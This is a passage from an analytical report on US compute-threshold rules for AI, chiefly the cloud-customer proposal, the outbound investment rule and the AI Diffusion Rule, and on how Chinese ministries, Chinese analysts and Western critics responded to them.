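China accepted, in a non-binding declaration, that developers should disclose the risks of their most powerful models. Beijing is therefore less likely to have regarded the US reporting requirement as hostile. But the declaration sets no compute figure and leaves disclosure voluntary, so China's acceptance of it does not amount to approval of the US threshold.

Competition within the Chinese bureaucracy is another reason for caution. *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, an analysis by the German China research institute MERICS, describes several agencies competing over AI diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration released the Global AI Governance Initiative, and weeks later the Ministry of Science and Technology attended the Bletchley summit, despite having no role in testing or certifying models. A technical American reporting rule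 did not clearly fall under the Foreign Ministry or MOFCOM, and officials elsewhere may have had views on it that neither ministry expressed.

### The cloud-customer proposal

The order's cloud provisions differed in that they would produce information about Chinese companies. Export controls stopped these companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them over the internet. On January 26, 2024, Raimondo said the department was starting to require American cloud firms to "tell us every time" a non-US entity trained a large language model on their machines. Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024) notes that she named no country.

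The department released its proposal that weekend and gave the public until April 29 to comment. Rozen and Hawkins (2024) reported in *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate* that cloud firms would have to budget for the identity checks the order had called for and report suspicious activity. The proposal followed the "know your customer" rules in banking, which make banks check who holds an account.

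Every foreign customer of an American cloud firm would have had to prove their identity, but only the training of large models would have had to be reported, under the order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Renting the roughly 29,000 H100s needed to reach that threshold in 100 days would cost about $210 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour. Few companies were renting that much computing power in early 2024, so the threshold would have affected almost no Chinese customers. The Diplomat's *The China-US Tech War Comes to the Cloud* criticized the proposal for leaving unclear whether the order's definitions would carry over.

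On January 29, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the plan and suggested that Washington could use it to "choke off" Chinese access to servers. Spokesperson Wang Wenbin replied briefly that AI needed a coordinated response, "not decoupling, severing of chains or fence-building", and urged Washington to respect market principles and fair competition, according to the official English version (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2024*, 2024). He did not mention the executive order, the compute threshold or customers' privacy, and did not threaten countermeasures.

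Wang Wenbin's "fence-building" remark answered the reporter's prediction more than the proposal itself, since a reporting duty doesn't have to exclude foreigners, just as banks that check identities still serve them. But the prediction had some basis. The Diplomat describes "special measures" in the draft that would allow cloud access for particular foreign customers to be restricted for up to a year at a time, and Rozen and Hawkins quote Raimondo calling it "very dangerous" for these models to reach people who "aren't our allies". Reporting could also support such restrictions, because a government has to identify Chinese customers before it can cut them off.

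The United States argued that it could not stop hackers from training harmful models on American machines without knowing who was renting them. Wang Wenbin did not address this argument or object to identity checks in principle. Such an objection would have been awkward because China's own Cybersecurity Law requires internet companies to verify their users' real names.

The Commerce Department had not made the proposal final when Biden left office a year later.

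### Whether Chinese developers needed American clouds

At least one Chinese commentator thought the plan would hardly matter. "A 'misfire' AI ban" (translated title), published on the technology news site 36kr on February 4, 2024, argued that Chinese developers mostly use Chinese cloud companies. It added that those with foreign subsidiaries might rent from American firms, but they spread their business among several suppliers and could move it. The analyst Hanna Dohmen summarized the article for ETO (2024), a Georgetown University project that tracks Chinese writing on technology.

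The Diplomat's article took the opposite view, describing China's growing computing power as broadly reliant on easy access to American cloud services. Neither the article nor Dohmen's summary of the 36kr piece gives any figures.

Both could be partly right, because they may be talking about different work. Most everyday computing by Chinese firms can run on Alibaba's or Tencent's servers, but the largest training runs need many of the newest chips in one place, and Chinese cloud companies could no longer buy those chips. The 36kr commentator conceded that China could not make the most advanced chips itself, then discussed how its cloud companies might still offer cheap services. That concession weakens the argument over time, because Chinese developers had more reason to rent abroad as American controls tightened, whatever they were doing in early 2024.

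Other sources offer better support for the prediction of a small effect. The Diplomat expected Chinese companies to evade the checks with shell companies or false identities, or to build on openly published models instead of training their own. Cloud firms had little commercial reason to scrutinize paying customers. According to Rozen and Hawkins, American providers also worried that they would lose business if allied countries did not impose similar rules.

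Dohmen warned that the 36kr piece was one analyst's view, and ETO lists its author as a "netizen", so it shouldn't be treated as representative of Chinese expert opinion. It does resemble the Foreign Ministry's answer in one way: its title describes the measure as a ban, although the proposal mostly required identification and reporting.

### The outbound investment thresholds

In October 2024 the US Treasury finished the rule that put Biden's August 2023 investment order into effect. It applied to American investors who put money into Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and it took effect on January 2, 2025. The AI part used compute in two ways:

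- Americans could not invest in the development of an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
- Below those lines but above 10^23 operations, they could invest and had to notify the Treasury within 30 days after completing the deal.

The rule also barred investment in AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes at any level of compute. It exempted most purchases of publicly traded shares.

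The ban began at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the executive order's reporting threshold, and the duty to notify began at 10^23, a thousandth of it. Under the H100 assumptions above, a developer could reach 10^25 operations in 100 days with about 2,900 chips.

Some of the best Chinese models of the time still fell below the ban's threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimated training compute of about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The same calculation for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens, gives about 7.8×10^24. On compute alone, an American fund could have invested in the development of either model and told the Treasury afterwards.

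In a background call archived by the American Presidency Project, US officials said they were concerned less about money than about the prestige, market access, and introductions to talent and other investors that tend to come with American investment. They argued that China had exploited these benefits to build up its military and intelligence capabilities.

China's replies were much harsher than its reply about cloud customers. Asked about the rule on October 29, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China "deplores and rejects" it, had protested to Washington and would take all necessary measures (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on October 29, 2024*, 2024). MOFCOM also protested and reserved the right to respond (Li, *China Firmly Opposes US Final Rule to Impose Investment Curbs*, TMTPost, 2024).

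MOFCOM objected that the rule was discriminatory and that most of the industries it covered had no bearing on national security, according to the China Daily article *China against latest US' restrictive investment measures* (Wang, 2024). The ministry also said that American business groups feared losing the Chinese market to foreign competitors.

The complaint about national security is partly persuasive when applied to the compute thresholds. An operation count measures the size of a training run but not its purpose, so a commercial chatbot could fall under the ban. The American reply is that a general-purpose model can have both military and commercial uses, and that an investor cannot keep it out of military hands. MOFCOM did not itself apply the complaint to thresholds, and neither ministry's reported comments mention operations or a compute figure.

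### Which thresholds drew criticism

Together with the Diffusion Rule, the cases suggest that Chinese ministries criticised compute thresholds that excluded or monitored Chinese users but ignored those that applied to American developers.

| Measure | Compute line | Consequence for Chinese companies | Response from Chinese ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reporting, October 2023 | 10^26 | None for training at home | No comment in Foreign Ministry transcripts or press reports of MOFCOM briefings |
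| Cloud-customer proposal, January 2024 | 10^26, under the interim definition | Identity checks, and reports on very large training runs | Foreign Ministry criticised it when asked |
| Outbound investment rule, October 2024 | 10^25 for the ban, 10^23 for notification | Loss of some American investors | Both condemned it and protested |
| Licence for closed weights, January 2025 | 10^26 | Presumption of denial | MOFCOM objected to controls on "model parameters" |

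The developer reporting requirement and the cloud proposal came from the same section of the same order and used the same 10^26 figure, but only the cloud proposal drew criticism. This suggests that Beijing was not objecting to the number, or to Washington setting one at all, since it could have raised either objection in October 2023 instead of waiting until January 2024. Beijing also responded more strongly to the measure with more serious consequences. It urged Washington to cooperate over the cloud plan but formally protested the investment ban. Part of that difference may be because the cloud plan was a draft and the investment rule was final.

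The comparison is weak because a reporter asked about the cloud proposal, but nobody asked about the reporting duty. The pattern is based on one silence and three criticisms, so the half that concerns American developers is only a reasonable guess.

China's well-documented objections had little to do with compute. MOFCOM attacked the US investment order in November 2023, when it contained no compute threshold, and used much the same arguments a year later, after the Treasury had added several. Chinese ministries objected in similar terms to chip controls and Russia sanctions, which have no training threshold. They objected to the treatment of Chinese companies, and the thresholds were a detail of how Washington decided which activities to cover.

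A single clear statement condemning the reporting duty on American developers could overturn the pattern. It might appear in a MOFCOM notice from late 2023, a Chinese-language answer missing from the English transcripts, or records of the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. China said afterwards that it had objected at the talks to American restrictions on Chinese AI, but it is unclear whether the reporting duty came up.

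Newer laws could provide a fairer test of the idea that Beijing objects to rules that exclude Chinese users but not to rules that only bind developers, if someone asks officials about them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also uses a 10^26 threshold, and requires large developers to publish safety plans without restricting Chinese customers. The idea would be wrong if a Chinese spokesperson called a law like that an attempt to suppress China, or if Beijing repeatedly declined to criticise measures that shut Chinese users out. One refusal would not be enough, because spokespeople often send reporters to "competent authorities" on subjects they would rather avoid.

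## What Chinese analysts said when the Diffusion Rule appeared

Chinese state newspapers quoted a few Chinese analysts and executives within two days of the Diffusion Rule's release. Most of them predicted that the rule would hurt American companies, slow China briefly if at all, and push Chinese firms to make better chips. They treated the rule as another attempt to keep chips from China, and none of their published remarks mention the 10^26 threshold, the country tiers or the rights of developing countries, which Guo had raised.

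### The first commentators

The earliest of these articles, *Chinese tech industry insider slams Biden administration’s last-minute AI chip rule* (Global Times, 2025), came out on the evening of January 14 and relied mostly on Hu Ming, a data-company executive. Three hours later, Global Times ran a longer story, *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* (Wang and Zhang, 2025), which added comments from Lü Xiang, a researcher at a state academy. The next morning, *Experts pan latest US export controls* (Fan, 2025) in China Daily quoted two more analysts, Zhou Mi and Xiang Ligang.

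| Commentator | Institution | Relation to the state or industry | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | Research institute under MOFCOM | A heavy blow to the global AI industry, and slower American progress |
| Xiang Ligang | Zhongguancun Modern Information Consumer Application Industry Technology Alliance | Telecom industry association, which Xiang heads | More Chinese research, and failure of the controls in the long term |
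| Lü Xiang | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | State academy under the central government | Losses for Nvidia, and a Chinese catch-up or even lead |
| Hu Ming | CCCC (Zhongwei) Big Data Technology | Company whose name suggests a link to a state-owned construction group | A "futile attempt" that may slow China temporarily |
| Executive surnamed Zhou | Unnamed chip company in Guangzhou | Chip industry | Little effect in the long run |

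None of the five was a disinterested outsider, though their predictions may still have been right. Zhou Mi works for an institute of the ministry that had already condemned the rule, and the remarks about damage to companies around the world closely follow that ministry's statement. The Guangzhou executive's company could gain customers if Chinese buyers stopped buying American chips.

### The backfire argument

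Together, their remarks form a single argument that the controls cost American companies sales, Chinese customers turn to Chinese suppliers, those suppliers learn to make better chips, and China catches up. No one commentator made the whole argument, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

Lü expected lost sales to hurt Nvidia because the Chinese market is so large. But earlier rules had already stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and the Diffusion Rule did not restrict its remaining sales. Nvidia was still selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fall just below the American limits. Those limits, which CCID sets out in its Chinese translation of the rule, depend on a chip's TPP and its "performance density", roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip was not restricted if its TPP was below 2,400 and its density below 3.2, and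 the H20 had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

Nvidia's new losses would therefore have come mostly from other countries. In *China's Response to the U.S. Expansion of Chip Restrictions*, an article for the commercial magazine Caixin Weekly, Du and Liu (2025) put a figure on Oracle's warning about Chinese competitors, writing that American companies' global chip market would shrink by 80 per cent. That number is hard to believe, because the United States and its 18 partners had no quotas and bought most of the world's advanced AI chips. Du and Liu also report that Nvidia's share price fell by more than 10 per cent within a week, which at least suggests that investors were worried.

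The claim about substitution is more convincing. Xiang thought the rule would motivate Chinese companies to spend more on research, and Hu thought temporary disruption would push them towards self-reliance. According to a photo caption in Du and Liu's article, three rounds of American chip sanctions had turned "domestic substitution" into a firm consensus. But if that consensus already existed, the Diffusion Rule can't have added much to it. It contributed mainly by making American chips harder to get through foreign subsidiaries and rented servers.

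The weakest step in this argument is the claim that more demand for Chinese chips would lead to better ones. Money and guaranteed customers help a chipmaker produce advanced chips only if it can get the necessary machines, which Washington had also restricted. The Guangzhou executive told Global Times that China had a surplus of low-performance chips, which wasted energy and space. That is a reason to want better chips, but it also suggests that China was still not making enough of them after more than two years of controls.

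Global Times presented Phytium as a success, reporting that the Tianjin chip company had sold more than 10 million CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers. In the evening story, Wang and Zhang changed these to graphics processors (GPUs), though the same sentence still ends by praising "domestic CPUs". The original version is almost certainly correct. AI training mainly uses GPUs and other specialised chips, so Phytium's CPU sales are little evidence of whether China could replace Nvidia.

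Lü called a Chinese catch-up a "matter of time" and suggested that it might come through a "shift in the race lane", a familiar Chinese image for overtaking a rival by taking a different technical route. Lü did not say which route, but Lu and Cai, two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, later used the same image for openly published AI models. In their article *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), they argue that Chinese developers can get strong results from limited computing power and spread their models without shipping hardware. If so, China could catch up in AI without first catching up in chips, which is the weakest step in the argument. But then better engineering would explain the catch-up at least as well as the controls do.

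### Whether the rule could do grave harm and still fail

Zhou Mi predicted a heavy blow and "uncontrollable risks" for the global AI industry, while Hu said the restrictions "do not carry much significance". Their assessments differed partly because Hu was describing the effect on China, while Zhou Mi was describing the effect on the whole industry, including American companies.

Zhou Mi's prediction of slower American progress is plausible if lost export revenue leaves chipmakers with less to spend on research. But the rule could also have helped American AI developers for a few years, even as it hurt Nvidia's business abroad. Buyers in early 2025 wanted more advanced AI chips than Nvidia could supply, so some of the chips it couldn't export would have gone to American data centres instead.

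Controls can hurt China in the short run and still fail in the long run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controls immediately halve China's AI computing power, but the extra investment they provoke raises its yearly growth from 50 to 70 per cent. China gets back to where it would have been without controls after *t* years, where 0.5 × 1.7^*t* = 1.5^*t*, or about five and a half years. If growth rises only to 55 per cent, it takes 21 years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the size of the response, which none of the commentators estimated. A government that cared mostly about the next five years might accept controls that failed after that.

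China could also catch up with the United States without having benefited from the controls. If it drew level in 2035 but would have done so in 2030 without them, Lü's prediction would be correct even though the controls had delayed China by five years. The controls would backfire in the strong sense only if China ended up ahead of where it would have been without them.

Hu's two predictions are harder to reconcile. Hu expected the effect on China to be "minimal" and also expected it to strengthen the country's commitment to making its own chips. But the restrictions would have to hurt Chinese companies to push them into a major effort, because otherwise they would have little new reason to change suppliers. Hu argued that the effect would be minimal because China has a vast range of uses in which to train and improve AI. Those uses supply data and paying customers, but they also increase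 the number of chips that China needs.

### How the newspapers chose their experts

All five commentators criticised the rule, but this is weak evidence of how many Chinese experts agreed with them. State newspapers choose whom to quote, and an analyst who thought the rule would work had good reasons not to say so to Global Times. Both papers also printed the comments alongside the ministries' statements and complaints from American industry, so everyone in the articles seemed to oppose the rule.

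On January 20, *US' AI export curbs dubbed unworkable* (Zhu, 2025) in China Daily quoted three "experts", all American: a think-tank analyst, an Oracle executive and a communication professor. The analyst, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said China would find workarounds and substitutes. His prediction was close to Xiang and Hu's, so the expectation of substitution was not limited to China or to people who answered to Beijing. The article quoted no defender of the rule from either country.

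The headline of Caixin's *China Was Ready for Biden’s 11th-Hour Tech Export Rules* (2025) is about as confident as anything in Global Times, which suggests that the optimism went beyond party newspapers. This is only modest evidence, because Caixin, a commercial outlet known for more independent reporting, also works under Chinese censorship.

The most useful remarks are probably the ones that didn't fit the newspapers' message. Hu and Lü both conceded that the restrictions might slow China down, in articles meant to show that the restrictions would fail. The most specific admission of weakness in the early coverage was the Guangzhou executive's remark about surplus low-performance chips. It appeared in the first Global Times story, but Wang and Zhang left it out of the version published three hours later, while keeping the executive's call for independently developed chips. They may have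 had an ordinary reason, such as space.

### A translation for officials

CCID prepared its translation of the rule for officials. The institute belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees China's chip industry. The translation is issue 690 of a series, and the distribution list on its last page includes ministry leaders and departments, local industry authorities, research units and trade associations. In the introductory note, CCID says it hopes the text will be of some help to "relevant departments".

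The note uses none of the language of the January statements. It describes the American aim roughly as BIS did, as tighter control of chips and models and an ecosystem that the United States and its allies can trust. The translation keeps, without rebuttal, BIS's claim that foreign military and intelligence agencies would use AI for surveillance in disregard of human rights. It lists Taiwan as "Taiwan", whereas Lu and Cai use the standard official phrase "China's Taiwan region". This suggests that the note was a working document for people who needed to know what the rule said.

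CCID translated more of BIS's explanation of the rule than of its legal text. The translation covers the case for worldwide licensing, the exceptions, the quarterly chip allocations for companies with national validated status, and the control on closed weights. It includes the US reason for setting that control at 10^26 operations: a lower threshold would not have worked because companies already stored models trained with less compute all over the world, and foreign developers could supply them too.

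BIS warned American cloud providers to be careful if the US subsidiary of a company from outside the top tier used their machines to train a closed model above the threshold. If a provider gave the subsidiary the finished weights, this could lead to an illegal export to the foreign parent, and the provider might be held partly responsible. The warning would have been especially relevant to Chinese companies with American subsidiaries.

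CCID left out some things that mattered to China. The translation does not give the size of the middle-tier country quota or mention the condition that companies seeking very large orders stop depending on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. That condition was probably the rule's most direct threat to Chinese exporters. Officials who relied on this document alone would have had a good account of how BIS justified the rule but learned little about how it might affect Huawei's sales abroad.

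The timing is also odd, because Washington had already said it would not enforce the rule, and the note doesn't mention that announcement. CCID may have finished the work earlier, or thought the rule was still worth studying as a guide to future American controls. The document is good evidence that specialists inside the system studied the rule's technical details, but it doesn't show that they shaped the ministries' statements in January or that anyone on the distribution list acted on it.

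### Longer analyses in 2025

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a longer analysis two days after the announcement. *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) describes an American strategy of spreading American AI abroad while cutting off the spread of Chinese AI. It argues that the goal is a global AI ecosystem without China.

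This is closer to what the Diffusion Rule was about than anything the January commentators said, because it concerns which country's technology the rest of the world will use. CICIR's researchers also avoid calling the rule futile. They write that the Trump administration and Nvidia thought it could help stop AI from spreading to China, but that it would burden American firms and push other countries towards the Chinese camp. Attributing this view to Americans allowed the researchers to report that the rule might partly work without saying so themselves.

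Chinese analysts predicted that Trump's controls on China would only tighten, and saw no relief in the rule's withdrawal. Washington had just issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. Global Times quoted an expert who called this guidance typical hegemonic thinking and long-arm jurisdiction. Chinese speakers had made the same accusations against the Diffusion Rule, although it sorted countries into tiers and the guidance did not.

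Academic writers gave the Diffusion Rule less attention. Lu and Cai, writing in the *Pacific Journal* in October 2025, mention it in a table comparing three periods of American AI policy. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, refer to it once, as a Biden policy that Trump repealed. Another Fudan article, by Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), covers American technology policy since 2017. They argue in its abstract that the United States has adopted the strategies of war, including attrition, denial and punishment, to widen its lead and preserve its hegemony.

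Lu and Cai come closest to describing a permanent American hierarchy. They argue that the American goal has changed from staying ahead of China to "locking in the gap", making it a structural divide that China cannot cross. But they date this change to Trump's second term and attribute it to the rapid progress of Chinese models. In their account, Biden wanted to keep the American lead while also building AI safety rules based on Executive Order 14110. They don't present the order as a measure against China. Their article has some factual problems, such as dating a Trump administration procurement measure to February 2024, when Biden was president. It is still good evidence of their view, which does not fit the claim that Chinese experts read both Biden measures as an attempt to fix China's place permanently.

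## The American security case and its critics outside China

Biden's officials said the Diffusion Rule was meant to keep the most capable AI away from China's military and intelligence services and to keep the United States ahead in AI. Most of the rule's critics outside China accepted the first aim but objected to how the rule treated everyone else. Some European critics also rejected the second aim.

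### The case for worldwide controls

In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated a finding from its first chip controls in 2022 that foreign militaries would use advanced AI to plan faster, manage supplies, and run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make a weapon. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, spoke about the rule the day after its release at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he adds targeting and command to the military uses and says he worried most about the next generations of models.

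To justify requiring a licence for a buyer in Brazil, BIS pointed to the Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries, which its existing controls had not stopped. Model weights were even harder to contain than smuggled chips, which customs officers can seize. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall a stolen file once the thief has copied it.

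BIS hoped the quotas would reduce diversion by limiting how many chips were available to divert and by giving companies a reason to accept security checks in exchange for more chips. Officials also presented the rule as a relief for small buyers. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) quotes an official who said that some countries had waited a very long time for licences, even for 64 chips. This relief helped buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who already needed licences. Buyers in Poland had not needed them, so for Poland the rule was only a new restriction.

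National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan justified the rule's timing by saying that American models were only six to 18 months ahead of China's, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*. A senior official warned in Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) that if the next administration froze the rule, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up computing sites in third countries.

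Estevez called export controls a hurdle and said that China would develop advanced models anyway. He also rejected the argument, popular with the Chinese analysts quoted that week, that controls push China to build its own chips. He thought Beijing had chosen that course by about 2015, with its Made in China 2025 industrial plan. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, pointed out that China had built up its electric-car industry without American export controls to provoke it. That is good evidence that the controls did not start China's drive for self-reliance, but they could still have strengthened it. Estevez conceded that they had probably made Beijing feel its choice was right.

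### The aim of staying ahead

Sullivan said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that the United States had a national security responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". He said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the United States led in AI and that it was critical to "keep it that way" (Fortune, 2025). The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

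These statements partly confirm what Guo said on January 14. Guo accused Washington of trying to maintain its supremacy, and Washington had announced the same aim in milder terms. The two governments disagreed about whether this was a legitimate security goal. BIS had a legal basis for saying it was, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS quotes, states that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology and manufacturing. But a definition that broad also helps explain why Beijing complains of "overstretching", since if losing the lead is a security threat, any foreign company that competes well enough is one too.

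A narrower defense of the lead is that it gives people time to prepare. BIS wrote that "staged" diffusion would let people study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the strongest weights and largest clusters spread around the world. On this view, who was ahead would matter little as long as dangerous models spread slowly.

The narrow defence can justify even the country quotas. BIS said that these would let middle-tier buyers develop any models "short of the frontier", so it intended even Switzerland and India to stay somewhat behind. It also gave a security reason for what looks like a wish to dominate friendly countries. It argued that thieves could steal from any foreign site, including one in an allied country with good export controls, and that the danger was greatest for the newest models. Someone who believed this could support the quotas without caring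 whether American companies made the most money, but officials made this defence harder to sustain by saying that they cared about that too.

### Supporters: Anthropic and CNAS

BIS invited comments on the rule until May 15, 2025, and the official record lists 67. Two of the rule's supporters published theirs on April 29.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the more enthusiastic. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to build such systems would gain a decisive advantage. It therefore opposed any pause in the rule, even to improve it. It also wanted the government to consider lowering the limit of about 1,700 chips for orders without a licence, since that limit let orders worth about $40 million go through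 without review.

The comment's examples of smuggling vary in quality. The 53,000 banned chips that smugglers sent to China through a South Korean company cannot have been advanced AI chips. They were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost roughly $25,000. A woman who hid processors in a fake baby bump was carrying ordinary Intel CPUs. A Singaporean fraud case over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic describes as a scheme to supply DeepSeek, is much closer to what BIS feared. So are press reports of smuggling deals worth more than $100 million each. Large-scale diversion was a reasonable concern, though the comment gives no total for it.

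Anthropic also described the rule's effects in terms that Beijing could have quoted against it. It wrote that China and other embargoed countries would be "frozen at the rule's current technology threshold" while American and partner companies bought better chips every year. By 2027, training on the older chips could cost ten times as much. The freeze applies only to imported chips, because no American rule could stop Huawei from improving its own. Still, Anthropic presented a widening gap as a benefit of the policy, which is close to the "locking in the gap" that Lu and Cai attributed to Washington.

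Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule. In its comment, it said that American AI developers were short of chips, and that in the near term there were too few chips and grid components to build data centres both at home and abroad. Limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for American ones, including Anthropic, and would hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. Anthropic's claims therefore need checking, but its interest alone is not grounds to dismiss them. Nvidia had the opposite interest, since it wanted to sell to as many buyers as possible, and it opposed the rule.

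The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, was more hesitant. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) supports the rule's core security goals but says the rule's complexity had caused "substantial concern" among partners. It urges the government not to write rules that it lacks the capacity to enforce. According to Estevez, BIS's budget had been nearly flat since 2010 apart from money for a new office, while its licensing work had at least doubled. The Diffusion Rule then added a worldwide licensing requirement.

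CNAS would have kept something like the quotas for countries able to "leapfrog" the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both were American security partners, and neither was under a US arms embargo. CNAS may have been partly concerned about diversion to China, but "leapfrog" refers to the Gulf states themselves getting ahead. This argument supports Guo's charge that Washington wanted supremacy over everyone, not just safety from China, more than any other argument made for the rule.

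### Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and said that officials had drafted it in secret and were trying to "rig market outcomes". IndustryWeek's *US Announces New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports* quotes the company's claim that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". The same article quotes John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, who complained that the rule came "without any meaningful input from industry" and would give up important markets to competitors.

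The administration denied that it had ignored companies. Raimondo said that her department had "taken pains" to consult them, and Sullivan described eight months of interagency meetings that considered the industry's views, according to Export Compliance Daily. The two accounts could both be true, because BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it, so companies could have had many meetings without ever seeing an official draft. The secrecy can't have been very strict, because an Oracle executive had already attacked the plan in a blog post on December 19. An official quoted in The Washington Times (2025) expected the next administration to make changes after reading the comments. This was a fair answer to the complaint about input, but it did little to help companies that were planning data centres in January.

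The warning about lost sales is harder to judge. Barath Harithas's CSIS paper *The AI Diffusion Framework* uses industry data to estimate that the United States and its 18 partners already had more than 75 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The quotas therefore mattered more for future growth and for particular companies. Oracle, for example, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the 7 per cent limit for a single middle-tier country.

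### The cost to middle-tier countries

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (January 23, 2025) predicted that the rule would push about 150 countries towards other suppliers, partly through stronger technology ties with China. It named Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE as capable of finding new sources of computing power. The article also objected that the limits would obstruct the many other uses of advanced chips besides AI, such as analysing data and generating graphics.

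The Brookings article overstates the shortage because it leaves out the national quotas and the exception for small orders, which were still open to a country that no American cloud company chose. Brookings reasoned that these companies, allowed to put up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 per cent in all of them together, would concentrate on three large markets and leave the rest "out in the cold".

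Harithas took the quotas into account and still thought they would do damage, mainly in a few countries with very large data-centre plans. Malaysia was the clearest case. Its capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including servers and cooling, that half could hold around 1.2 million of them, more than twenty times the national quota. Validated companies could import more, but developers with loans to repay might not be able to wait for approval, and Harithas expected many to lease their buildings to American cloud companies instead.

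Malaysia also provides the strongest support for the American argument. By 2027, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there, or about 18 per cent of the projected total. Much of the growth the rule threatened therefore came from Chinese demand for computing power outside China, which BIS was trying to stop. If Washington blocked that demand, Malaysian landlords would have lost a good customer.

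The paper lists other countries with plans at risk. India had about three gigawatts of capacity on the way, and a Brazilian company had proposed a $90 billion "AI City". The quota was fixed at the computing power of 50,000 H100s, equivalent to about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, so it would have shrunk relative to the largest American clusters as they grew.

Harithas cared most about the resentment this would cause, arguing that telling a country it was never going to lead in AI is different from forbidding it to try. Harithas predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitterly slighted, and that some middle-tier countries might build a "Third Way" with cheaper chips and openly published models, many of them Chinese. The rule did not last long enough to test these predictions. Harithas also thought Trump would probably keep and expand the rule, which proved wrong.

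The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and 17 in the middle. On January 13, the day of its release, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement of concern about the limits on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The Commission speaks for the whole bloc, so its statement is only indirect evidence of what the Polish or Austrian government thought. It is not evidence of opinion in Asia, Africa or Latin America, where most of the middle tier was.

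In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a commentary published on February 12, the MERICS analysts Antonia Hmaidi and Wendy Chang explained the problem for Europe. They gave the example of a cloud company with customers in Austria, a middle-tier country. The company might put its data centre in Germany, where it would need no permit, although the EU is supposed to be a single market. Hmaidi and Chang admitted that the quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run. Their larger complaint was that dividing the world into blocs and treating AI as a strategic weapon "smacks of Cold War thinking". Like Harithas, they expected Trump to keep the rule.

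### Where the critics agreed with Beijing

| Chinese objection | Critics with a similar view | Where they differed from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The rule hurts American companies | Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association, Brookings | They wanted American companies to keep their lead |
| It extends American control over other countries' trade | Hmaidi and Chang, Nvidia | Nvidia was defending its own sales |
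| It sorts countries into tiers | Hmaidi and Chang, CSIS, the European Commission | The Commission sought better treatment for EU members |
| It serves American supremacy | Hmaidi and Chang | They thought allies shared the aim of limiting China's military |
| It holds back developing countries | CSIS, Brookings | They feared that those countries would turn away from the United States |
| It suppresses China | None | Most accepted the ban on advanced chips for China |

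The overlap is large but somewhat misleading, because the American critics mostly shared the goal that Guo condemned. Brookings objected that the rule would weaken American leadership, and Nvidia objected that it would waste an American advantage. CSIS wanted a new category for middle-tier countries with large investments, so that they would keep relying on American technology. If the United States had adopted these critics' proposals, it might have gained more influence over the world's AI, and China would still have been unable to buy the best chips.

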